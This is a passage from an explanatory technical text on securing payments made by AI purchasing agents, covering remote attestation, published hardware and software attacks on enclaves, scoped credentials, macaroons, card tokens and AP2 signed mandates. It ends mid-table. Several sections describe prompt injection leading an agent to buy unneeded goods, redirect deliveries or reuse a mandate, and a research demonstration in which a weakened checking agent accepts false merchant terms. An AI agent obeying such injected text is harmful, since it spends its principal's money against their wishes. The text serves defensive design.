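A machine's owner can use secure boot alone, but a wallet service can't see which software a customer's machine has started. Remote attestation gives the service signed evidence of this. RFC 9334, which the IETF published in 2023, defines the roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. (This verifier is different from a payment verifier, which checks credentials and mandates.) An endorser, usually the chipmaker, vouches for the key that signs the evidence. A reference value provider, usually the software's publisher, supplies the correct measurements.

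Suppose the wallet service accepts payment requests only from the approved version of the purchasing agent. It sends the agent's machine a fresh random value. Security hardware in the machine signs a report containing that value, the measurements and the firmware version. The verifier, which may be the wallet service itself, traces the signature back to the chipmaker, compares the measurements with the reference values and rejects outdated firmware. If all the checks pass, the wallet service accepts requests from that machine.

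The wallet service also has to know that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. In all seven, an attacker could relay a genuine server's report while the client sent its data to a malicious server. The weakness affected a system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers the risk lower if the report includes the server's certificate, because the attacker then also needs a private key from the genuine machine. On Sakurai's assumptions, only a physical attack would reveal that key.

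### Wallet services and enclaves

Some wallet services run their signing code in an enclave so that even their own administrators can't read customers' keys. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software from reading it, including the hypervisor, which cloud companies use to run many customers' virtual machines on one server. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

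Turnkey, a wallet company, uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In a typical setup like this, the wallet company stores only an encrypted copy of the customer's private key. The enclave sends its attestation report to a key-management service, which releases the decryption key only if the measurement in the report matches that of the approved signing code. The enclave then decrypts the private key in protected memory. For each payment, it checks who sent the request and whether the request meets the owner's rules, signs the transfer and returns only the signature. If a dishonest employee installs a version of the code that copies keys, the measurement changes and the service does not release the decryption key.

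Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes moving this check to the blockchain, where the wallet would be a program that pays only if the agent proves it is running approved code in an enclave. To avoid relying on a single enclave, the design could borrow from Shade, an existing system in which several enclaves must approve a transaction. Acharya supports the proposal with a qualitative security analysis but no measurements.

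Customers who use enclaves must still trust other companies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that they still rely on AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware. They also rely on whoever houses the server not to tamper with its hardware. In a public cloud, that is usually the company whose hypervisor the enclave is supposed to guard against.

### Physical attacks for under $1,000

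In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that tampering with the hardware costs much less than many enclave operators had assumed. Their three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) use an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploit the deterministic encryption that server processors use to protect large amounts of memory quickly, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

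Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which gives the attacker a second way to reach the enclave's data. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the device costs less than €50. WireTap records encrypted traffic and builds a dictionary matching ciphertext to the data it represents. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

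*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap's method to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, for less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The researchers recorded memory traffic while an Intel enclave made an ECDSA signature. The signing code fills a table with precomputed values, then looks up entries according to the bits of the secret number *n*. Each entry had the same ciphertext every time, so they could see which entries the code used and work out *n*. As with EUCLEAK, *n* gave them the private key.

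The stolen key authenticates the machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues used it to sign false reports for software that ran without any protection, while the machine's status remained fully up to date. The services they showed to be vulnerable include BuilderNet, which helps assemble Ethereum blocks and handles millions of dollars a month.

Neither chipmaker treated these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was not meant to prevent WireTap or Battering RAM, and it did not plan to assign them CVEs, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. It recommended a setting on newer processors that gives more protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position after the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out a fix, saying that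 SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre. It is much less reasonable for blockchain services that let anyone join with a home machine that presents a valid attestation report, because the machine's owner may be the attacker.

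In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a device, described in *DDRop*, that makes a server's memory discard new data without alerting the processor. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. Even if the key stays secret, an attacker could in principle get past the purchasing agent's $2,000 daily limit if an enclave kept the daily total in memory, by repeatedly resetting that total to an earlier value.

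### Attacks that need only software

Guarding the building doesn't protect a server from an intruder who controls its software. AMD designed SEV-SNP to defend against such an intruder, but researchers broke it in several ways in 2026.

One attack defeated AMD's protection against outdated firmware. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, fewer times for newer firmware. Newer firmware can compute an older version's key by hashing further, but older firmware would have to reverse the hash to compute a newer key, so it can't sign reports as if it were new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the seed itself on EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, starting from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 and that remains in the chips' boot ROM.

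The 256 bits of the seed are stored in fuses, which software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. The attacker writes a 1 to one fuse, restarts the machine and looks at the attestation key. The key changes if the bit was 0 and stays the same if it was already 1. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the original seed and can forge reports for any firmware version.

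AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But a wallet service that receives a report from one of these chips cannot rely on the firmware version shown, because the attacker can make the report show the latest one.

*Mior* (2026) attacks SEV-SNP while the server starts. A malicious host redirects the security processor's memory access to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks still pass, but the table that should protect customers' memory is never set up. The host can then read and change a customer's virtual machine or forge its attestation reports. Another 2026 attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache.

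| Attack | Year | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Access to data in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical access and about $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys from AMD SEV-SNP |
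| Seed extraction | 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged reports from AMD EPYC Milan |
| DDRop | 2026 | Physical access, control of the host and a low-cost device | Forged Intel TDX reports; interference with AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior | 2026 | Control of the host's software | Access to AMD SEV-SNP memory; forged reports |
| Skyfall | 2026 | Control of the host's software | Data from AMD SEV-SNP |

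If the enclave holds both the key and the spending rules, an attacker who compromises it can take the firm's whole $50,000. If a separate service enforces the rules and must also sign transactions, the limit remains $2,000 a day.

### Evidence of who owns the machine

The main response to the physical attacks has been to identify whose building a server is in. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's scheme, in which a cloud company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. The verifier compares the machine's identity in that statement with the one in the attestation report. An attacker with a server at home can produce a report but not a matching statement from a reputable cloud company.

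Intel's scheme works only with Intel processors. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same job on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and added about five milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel machines. The owner can also withdraw its statement about a compromised machine without waiting for the chipmaker. Neither scheme protects against the owner's staff, or against an intruder who uses an attack like Mior on a server that belongs to the cloud company.

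### Approved code with an attacker's instructions

Even a perfect attestation report wouldn't reveal prompt injection, because a measurement records what Asad and colleagues call "identity, not behavior". If the purchasing agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to buy unneeded toner, its program, model and settings stay the same. The text arrives as data after the measurements are complete, so the register still contains 43, the sealed key still works and the wallet service receives a correct report.

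An enclave stops outsiders from directly changing an agent's code and memory, but the agent can still follow malicious instructions in text it was supposed to read. Acharya therefore overstates the protection by writing that enclaves guarantee the integrity of an agent's reasoning.

Attestation is more useful for a program whose behaviour can be predicted. A short program that holds the key and refuses payments above $500 will refuse a $3,000 request whatever the agent has read. An auditor can read its code once, and a matching measurement then shows that the same code is running. Nobody can work out from an LLM's code and model how it will respond to every web page, so the firm gains more from putting the signing program in an enclave than the agent.

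## Scoped credentials

A scoped credential works only for certain payments, and a bank, card company or wallet service refuses the rest. A firm can use one to limit what its purchasing agent can pay for, since it cannot predict how the agent will react to every web page. An agent with the firm's card number, by contrast, can pay almost any merchant up to the card's limit, and one with the firm's bank login can often add new payees as well.

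### Payee, amount, currency, time, purpose and holder

The payee limit is usually an allow-list, which for the purchasing agent contains ten suppliers. The list should identify each supplier by a bank account number, a card merchant identifier or a blockchain address rather than by name, because anyone can open an account under a similar name. If one of the ten is an online marketplace, the list also lets the agent pay any seller there. The agent must not be able to edit the list, because it could then add payees.

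A credential can fix the exact amount, such as $320, or set a maximum, such as $500. A maximum leaves room for tax and shipping, but also for overcharging. A number in a credential can't enforce the $2,000 daily limit by itself, because someone has to keep a running total. A cap also needs a currency, because a cap of "500" alone would allow a payment of 500 Kuwaiti dinars, worth roughly $1,600.

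A time limit makes a stolen credential useless once it expires, and can also confine payments to office hours. Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce. The firm may want the agent to buy only packaging, toner and spare parts, but a bank normally receives an amount and an account number, not a list of goods. Card companies can use merchant categories as a rough substitute.

The last limit, holder, determines who may present the credential. *Provable Authority* lists further fields, including which payment systems the agent may use, which payments need extra approval, and whether the agent may pass its authority on to another agent.

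### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, overwrote the company's billing records (Hardy, *The Confused Deputy*, 1988). Customers used the compiler to translate source code into runnable programs and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

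The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It had permissions from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

A purchasing agent with the firm's bank login can pay on the firm's authority, but it may get the account number from a web page or an email. If the agent accepts a forged invoice with a new account number, it uses that authority to pay the attacker.

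Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and no customer had one for the billing file. The equivalent for payments is a credential tied to one supplier's account. An attacker can put any account number in an invoice but can't include a credential that the firm never issued.

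*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes information that may influence a decision from information that may grant authority. The agent can take prices and stock levels from a supplier's page, but the account number should come from the firm's own supplier list.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without that person's password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A thief might find one in a log file or run a fake service that collects them.

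In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify a way to make a stolen token useless without the agent's private key. The agent creates a key pair and, when it requests a token, signs a proof that it has the private key. The authorization server then issues a token tied to the public key. For each request that uses the token, the agent signs a new proof containing the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the token's key and that the proof matches the request.

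Mutual TLS also binds a token to a private key. When the agent and the service set up their encrypted connection, the agent presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. DPoP suits programs for which mutual TLS is impractical, such as those that run in a browser.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, which usually contains a payment's amount and payee. The encrypted connection protects them on the way to the bank, but malware on the agent's computer can change them before they leave. Fett and colleagues also warn that malicious code inside the program can sign proofs dated in the future and send them to an attacker along with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh value chosen by the service.

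### A permission for one payment

An ordinary OAuth token might allow its holder to "make payments", which is far too broad for the purchasing agent. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a more detailed request. Their example is a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A". Adapted to the firm's $320 packaging order, it could look like this:

```
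{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "320.00"},
  "creditorName": "Supplier A",
  "creditorAccount": {"accountNumber": "44170092"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Order 1182"
}
```

The type tells the bank which fields to expect, and the actions let the agent start the payment and check its status, but not cancel it. The bank then handles the request as follows:

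1. The agent's software sends the request to the bank's authorization server. It should sign the request or send it directly, because a request that passes through a browser can be altered there.
2. The server rejects the request if the type is unknown, a required field is missing or a field has an invalid value.
3. The server asks a person at the firm to approve the payment. For a program that acts without a user present, it can instead check a policy that the firm set earlier.
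4. The server issues a token and returns the permission it has granted, which may be narrower than the one requested.
5. The agent sends the payment and the token to the bank's payment server, which compares the two and refuses a payment to any other account or for any other amount.

An autonomous payer needs the policy check in step 3, since having a person approve every $320 order would save little work over having them make the payment. The bank enforces the payee, amount and currency. It can record the order number, but it can't tell whether order 1182 was for packaging.

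The standard lets each bank decide what each field means. One bank might treat "320.00" as an exact amount and another as a maximum. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no general method for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another. A firm with accounts at two banks has to check each bank's rules.

### Macaroons

Sometimes an agent needs to pass on part of its authority. For example, the purchasing agent might leave checkout to a separate program, which needs permission for that order only. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

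Macaroons rely on HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Without the key, nobody can compute the right result for a new message. The wallet service has a secret key K and gives the macaroon an identifier, id. It then computes:

sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)

Each limit, called a caveat, changes the signature:

sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i−1), caveat_i)

The old signature serves as the key for the next one. A macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature.

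A toy version of HMAC can join the key and the message, then apply the toy hash from the measured-boot example, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. In this example, the key K is 42, and two-digit codes stand for the identifier and the caveats.

| Who adds it | Message | Code | Input → signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet service | Identifier | 07 | 4207 → 35 |
| Wallet service | Amount at most $500 | 50 | 3550 → 66 |
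| Purchasing agent | Payee is Supplier A | 11 | 6611 → 31 |
| Purchasing agent | Amount at most $320 | 32 | 3132 → 08 |

The agent receives the macaroon with signature 66, adds two caveats and gives the checkout program the version with signature 08. When the checkout program pays, the wallet service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with 08. It also checks the payment against every caveat.

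If the checkout program deletes the $320 caveat, the service computes the signature as 31, but the program has only 08. To find 31, the program would have to reverse HMAC, which is infeasible with real signatures of 128 bits or more. Adding a caveat such as "amount at most $10,000" doesn't raise the limit, because the payment must still satisfy the earlier caveats.

The agent still has the macaroon with signature 66, however, and an attacker who controls the agent can use it for up to $500. Narrowing therefore helps only if the weaker program receives the narrowed copy and nothing else. Zhou and Zhang point out a related weakness in systems that use an AI model to choose the scope. The cryptography prevents later holders from widening the scope, but it doesn't stop the model from choosing one that is too wide.

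Macaroons can also require evidence from another service, such as confirmation that the firm's accounting system has a matching order. They are bearer credentials unless a caveat ties them to a key. Only the service that has K can check them. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use them.

### Card tokens and virtual cards

Most online shops accept card numbers, not macaroons. Card companies have therefore attached limits to substitutes that work in existing checkouts.

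A network token is a card token that the card network itself issues. Visa describes the tokens in its partnership with OpenAI as tied to specific agents and uses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, users can set spending caps and restrict merchants. Global News reports that the agent may pay only merchants approved by OpenAI, so users don't fully control which merchants are allowed. The network can refuse a token used outside its permitted setting, while the card's issuer, usually a bank, approves or declines the amount.

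A single-use virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for one purchase and cancels after the first charge. The firm could set the card's limit at $320 for the packaging order and, with some issuers, restrict it to one merchant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes companies building cards for AI agents that cover anything from one transaction to a recurring budget. The shop doesn't have to change its checkout. A thief who gets the number before the agent uses it can spend up to $320, but only at the permitted merchant if the issuer enforces that restriction.

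Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens reduce that risk by limiting each token to one seller. The agent's platform creates the token for that seller, with a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. The seller submits the token to Stripe, which refuses a charge outside those limits. A copied token is therefore of little use to anyone except the named seller.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the general form of this exchange. The platform sends the card details and an allowance to the seller's payment processor, which returns an identifier to use in place of the card. The allowance also names the checkout session, so the seller can't use the identifier for a different basket. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which relied on this arrangement, closed in March 2026 after few people used it, according to The Next Web.

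OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and initially limited to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the real card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or similar check, after which the network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.

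Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) mentions no payee or amount among the token's contents, so those limits may depend on the user's approval rather than the token. A person approves every purchase, so an agent using the wallet is not yet an autonomous payer. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within a spending limit, category or time period.

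| Credential | Who enforces payee | Who enforces amount and currency | Who enforces time | Who enforces purpose | Who enforces holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank token for one payment | Bank | Bank | Bank | Usually nobody | Bank, if the token is tied to a key |
| Macaroon | Issuing service | Issuing service | Issuing service | Issuing service, if it receives the order | Issuing service, if a caveat names a key |
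| Network token | Network or agent's platform | Card issuer; platform for the user's caps | Network | Agent's platform, if at all | Network |
| Single-use virtual card | Card issuer, by merchant or category | Card issuer | Card issuer | Card issuer, by category only | Nobody |
| Shared Payment Token | Stripe | Stripe | Stripe | Usually nobody | Stripe, which checks the seller |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User, at approval | User, at approval; card issuer | Network | User, at approval | Wallet, through the security check |

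Blockchain wallets can enforce similar limits through delegations, in which the wallet's own program checks each transfer.

### Failed purchases and pressure to widen the scope

Narrow credentials can also block legitimate purchases. A $310 order with $15 for shipping exceeds a $320 limit. A supplier that changes banks comes off the allow-list until someone verifies the new account. A purchase within the credential's scope can still fail. Pogorelec notes that fraud filters may reject genuine purchases by agents, and *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers ban AI agents.

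Each exception takes up someone's time. If the purchasing agent places four orders a day and a person has to approve a new credential for each, that person handles 20 approvals in a working week. With one standing credential for the ten suppliers, the person handles only the exceptions, but the credential can be used to spend up to $500 at any of the ten suppliers at any time.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that when a token doesn't cover a request, the server can return the exact permission the agent should ask for next. This would speed up recovery from a refusal and save the developer from guessing, but it would also make it easy to widen the scope after every refusal, especially if the person approving requests has stopped reading them.

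Hardy describes how such repairs piled up at Tymshare, where each new restriction broke legitimate programs, each new exception opened security holes, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. A firm whose agent fails on a $560 order every month will be tempted to raise the cap to $1,000, which would double the possible loss from every other payment. A single-use credential for each $560 order lets the payment through without changing the standing limit.

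### Unwanted payments within the scope

An agent can use a credential within its scope and still act against the principal's wishes. PYMNTS gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere and accepts it, the payment stays within the card's limit but goes to a seller the company never approved.

A payee limit would stop that purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from ordering $450 of unneeded toner from an approved supplier or choosing the wrong size of box. Fortune (2026) reports that banks worry about fraud claims from customers whose agents use their cards. Visa plans to apply its usual tests of whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Intent is hard to establish when the customer approved a budget and the agent chose the goods.

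The objection is correct, but a narrow scope still makes fraud less profitable. If an agent has the firm's bank login, injected text can make it send $50,000 to the attacker's account. If its credential only lets it pay ten suppliers, the money can only go to those suppliers, and the attacker gains nothing unless the supplier paid is dishonest or the attacker can get hold of the goods.

An attacker may be able to get the goods easily, because none of the six limits covers the delivery address. Injected text could make the agent order $450 of toner from an approved supplier and send it to the attacker. If a supplier sells gift cards, the attacker needs only the codes. Banks and card issuers usually don't know the delivery address or which items were ordered, so the supplier or a program that reads the whole order has to check them. Either can compare the order with a signed mandate, such as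 those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

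## Signed payment mandates

When the purchasing agent pays Supplier A with a valid card token, the bank can't tell whether the firm wanted boxes or gift cards. Supplier A knows what is in the order but not whether the firm approved it, so it could lose the goods and the money if the firm disputes the charge. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) lists both problems: merchants without proof of the agent's authority face more disputed charges, and payment networks can't tell who authorised the purchase.

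A mandate is a statement, signed by the principal, of what the payer may buy or pay, and it serves as evidence of that permission. Google announced AP2, the best-known mandate protocol, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is absent (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

AP2 defines five roles. The shopping agent (here, the purchasing agent) assembles the order, and the merchant fulfils it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the firm's card details and releases a payment token. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars LLMs from running the trusted surface. It also requires ordinary, predictable code for every check, even if an LLM handles the rest of a company's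 communication.

### A $420 order while the employee is away

Suppose the firm needs 12 packs of shipping boxes. An employee tells the agent to buy either of two suitable types from Supplier A for at most $450, then leaves. AP2 uses a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each has an open version, which contains limits, and a closed version, which contains the final order.

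| Document | Who signs | Content for this order |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Employee, through the trusted surface | 12 packs of either type; Supplier A only; agent's public key; expiry time |
| Open payment mandate | Employee, through the trusted surface | At most $450; Supplier A only; the firm's card; agent's public key; expiry time; hash of the open checkout mandate |
| Checkout | Supplier A | 12 packs at $35, total $420 |
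| Closed checkout mandate | Purchasing agent | The signed checkout and its hash |
| Closed payment mandate | Purchasing agent | $420 to Supplier A from the firm's card; the same checkout hash |
| Checkout receipt | Supplier A | Success or error; order number; hash of the closed checkout mandate |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Success or error; payment number; hash of the closed payment mandate |

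The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts both open mandates. The trusted surface displays them, and the employee approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.
2. After the employee leaves, the agent fills a basket and Supplier A returns a signed checkout for $420.
3. The agent completes both closed mandates and signs them with its own private key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider traces the signatures back to the employee's approval, checks the payee, card and amount, and returns a token for this purchase.
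5. The agent sends the token and the two checkout mandates to Supplier A, which checks that the order matches its latest checkout and the employee's limits.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and collects the $420.
7. The processor and Supplier A return signed receipts, which the firm can also use in a later dispute.

Open mandates contain the agent's public key, so, like key-bound tokens, they work only with the matching private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour.

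Supplier A and the credential provider also need a reason to trust the employee's signature. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two methods. The employee can sign with a digital credential from an issuer that both parties already trust, such as a bank. Or the company that provides the agent can sign after getting the employee's consent. The second method is simpler, but every merchant has to decide which agent companies to trust, and each company has to prevent the agent from accessing its signing key.

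Only Supplier A, or a company it hires, checks the goods against the employee's limits. The payment mandates don't list the goods, so the credential provider would approve $420 for gift cards just as it would for boxes. If Supplier A is dishonest and skips its check, the payment goes through, and the firm can show the mismatch only afterwards.

AP2 doesn't restrict the delivery address by default either, because its two standard checkout limits cover only merchants and items. Developers may define new limits, including one for the address, but a merchant that doesn't recognise a limit in the mandate must refuse the order. The merchant can then ask the employee to approve the purchase directly, which makes it safe but means the purchase is no longer autonomous.

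### One hash for the purchase and the payment

Supplier A's signed checkout ties the two closed mandates together. The agent computes its hash once and puts the result in both:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

If the number 420 stands for the whole checkout, the toy hash from the measured-boot example gives 54, and both closed mandates contain 54. If someone attaches the payment mandate to a $450 checkout, the check fails because that checkout's hash is 61. Changing the 54 in the payment mandate to 61 would invalidate the agent's signature.

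Two more hashes connect the closed mandates to what the employee approved. Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open version, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive one. The open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't use the money approved for boxes to buy something under another checkout mandate.

The scheme also limits what each party learns. The credential provider receives the checkout's hash but not the basket. It can't discover the contents by hashing likely orders, because the hash also covers Supplier A's signature, which includes a random value. If the open mandate listed all ten suppliers, it would contain a hash for each, computed from the supplier's details and a random number. The agent would reveal only Supplier A's details and random number, so Supplier A could confirm that it was listed without learning who the other nine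 were.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a common format for proving what a user authorised. Its draft, version 0.1, uses a chain of three credentials. In the first, which lasts about a year, the credential provider connects the user's card to a key on their device. The user's device signs the second, which sets limits, names the agent's key and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. The agent signs the third for one purchase, and it expires after about five minutes. It has one part for the payment network and another for the merchant, linked by a checkout hash as in AP2.

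The second credential's 30-day life is convenient for repeat orders, but it gives anyone who steals the agent's private key more time to use the credential before it expires or the firm revokes it.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates what an agent may do, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence that the user approved it. Verifiable Intent also works without AP2, and Mastercard designed it for other companies' payment networks as well as its own. It enforces limits on amount, payee and merchant, but not on a product's name, brand, colour or size, which are informational only. A firm that needs a particular size of box should therefore list that box's product code as a permitted item.

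Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Its working groups are developing them into standards. Kaushik worries that without this work, companies would describe consent and limits in incompatible ways, and a merchant might interpret a limit differently from a bank.

### Reuse of an open mandate

The checkout hash prevents anyone from moving a payment to another order, but the agent can still sign several orders. If injected text makes the agent buy the boxes four times, Supplier A issues four checkouts, each with a different hash. The agent can sign a new pair of closed mandates for each checkout under the same open mandates. Every pair passes the signature, hash, payee and amount checks, and the firm pays $1,680 instead of $420. A separate $2,000 daily limit wouldn't block an order until the fifth, which would bring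 the total to $2,100.

AP2's main defence against double spending is a rule that forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This defence depends on the agent following the rule, even though AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. AP2 permits credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to.

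AP2 suggests allowing access to the agent's signing key only through ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, and keeping the receipts where the LLM can't alter them. This should protect against injected text, because the LLM can only request a signature. It doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the computer running the code. Supplier A also can't tell from a signature whether the agent's system includes such code.

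The firm therefore needs a verifier that keeps a record of earlier payments. Supplier A could refuse a second order under the same mandate, but if the mandate listed ten suppliers, each would see only its own orders. A payment processor sees only payments to the merchants it serves. The credential provider is best placed to keep the record, because it checks the payment mandate before it releases any money. For each open mandate, it should store how often the agent has used it and for how much. It must check and update that record in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

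One provider's record is complete only if the mandate limits payment to that provider's cards and accounts. The firm can ensure this by naming one card in the open mandate. If the mandate permits several providers, they have to share a record, perhaps through the card network.

For repeat purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a limit on the number of payments and a total budget. Enforcing either limit requires tracking earlier payments. AP2 doesn't explicitly assign this task, but it requires the credential provider and any participating network to check every limit in the payment mandate, which implies that they must do the tracking. A firm could try to require the same tracking for a one-off order by setting the maximum number of payments to one, but the wording is unclear about whether the current payment counts toward that maximum. A verifier that counts only earlier payments would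 allow two.

The budget also covers the mandate's whole life, so to enforce its $2,000 daily limit, the firm would need to issue a new mandate each morning with a $2,000 budget and a one-day expiry. AP2's "daily" frequency setting doesn't cap daily spending, because it limits how often the agent can pay rather than how much.

Inconsistent units in the draft can also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so $450 should appear as 45000, but its example contains 100.50, which looks like dollars. A verifier that followed the example would read the firm's $450 limit as $45,000.

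PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a draft from EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, for services that would register a customer's instructions and make them available throughout a series of purchases. In its example, three $70 purchases may fit a monthly limit while the fourth exceeds it, even though the card credential is still valid. A shared record would help when several companies handle payments under one mandate, but those companies would then depend on another service.

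### Valid mandates for unintended purchases

Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, looked at what happens before anyone signs. They analysed version 0.2 in August 2026 across five architectures:

- one agent each for buyer and merchant
- the same pair, each with its own server for outside tools
- several cooperating agents on each side
- a marketplace that represents many sellers
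- a tool server that buyer and merchant share

The paper identifies 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one architecture. Its central finding is that an attacker who manipulates the agent's information can get it to produce a valid mandate for a purchase the user didn't intend, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

Each rating averages a standard severity score for software flaws with a score for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. For false information fed to the agent before signing, this gives 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0 for a high rating. Reuse of mandates scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can spend under the same mandate at once. Both scores are slightly below the threshold, so it is not among the eight rated high.

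Eight outside experts using the same method matched the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. That makes the scoring reproducible, but the scores measure severity with no mitigations in place and don't reflect how often attacks occur.

In the main demonstration, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. Several agents prepare the purchase, and one compares the draft mandates with the request. An earlier change to that agent's instructions lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The resulting draft mandate has an $80 maximum and no payee limit.

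The approval screen describes these terms as room for adjustment at checkout, and the user accepts. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the payment is within the signed limit. The attack depends on a weakened checking agent and a user who approves the higher figure, so it shows a risk of badly built systems rather than a flaw in AP2's signatures.

The other four demonstrations cover the remaining high-rated threats.

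| Demonstration | What goes wrong | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera purchase | A merchant's false terms raise the limit from $50 to $80 | Apply a fixed rule outside the model; show the exact maximum and any missing payee limit on the approval screen |
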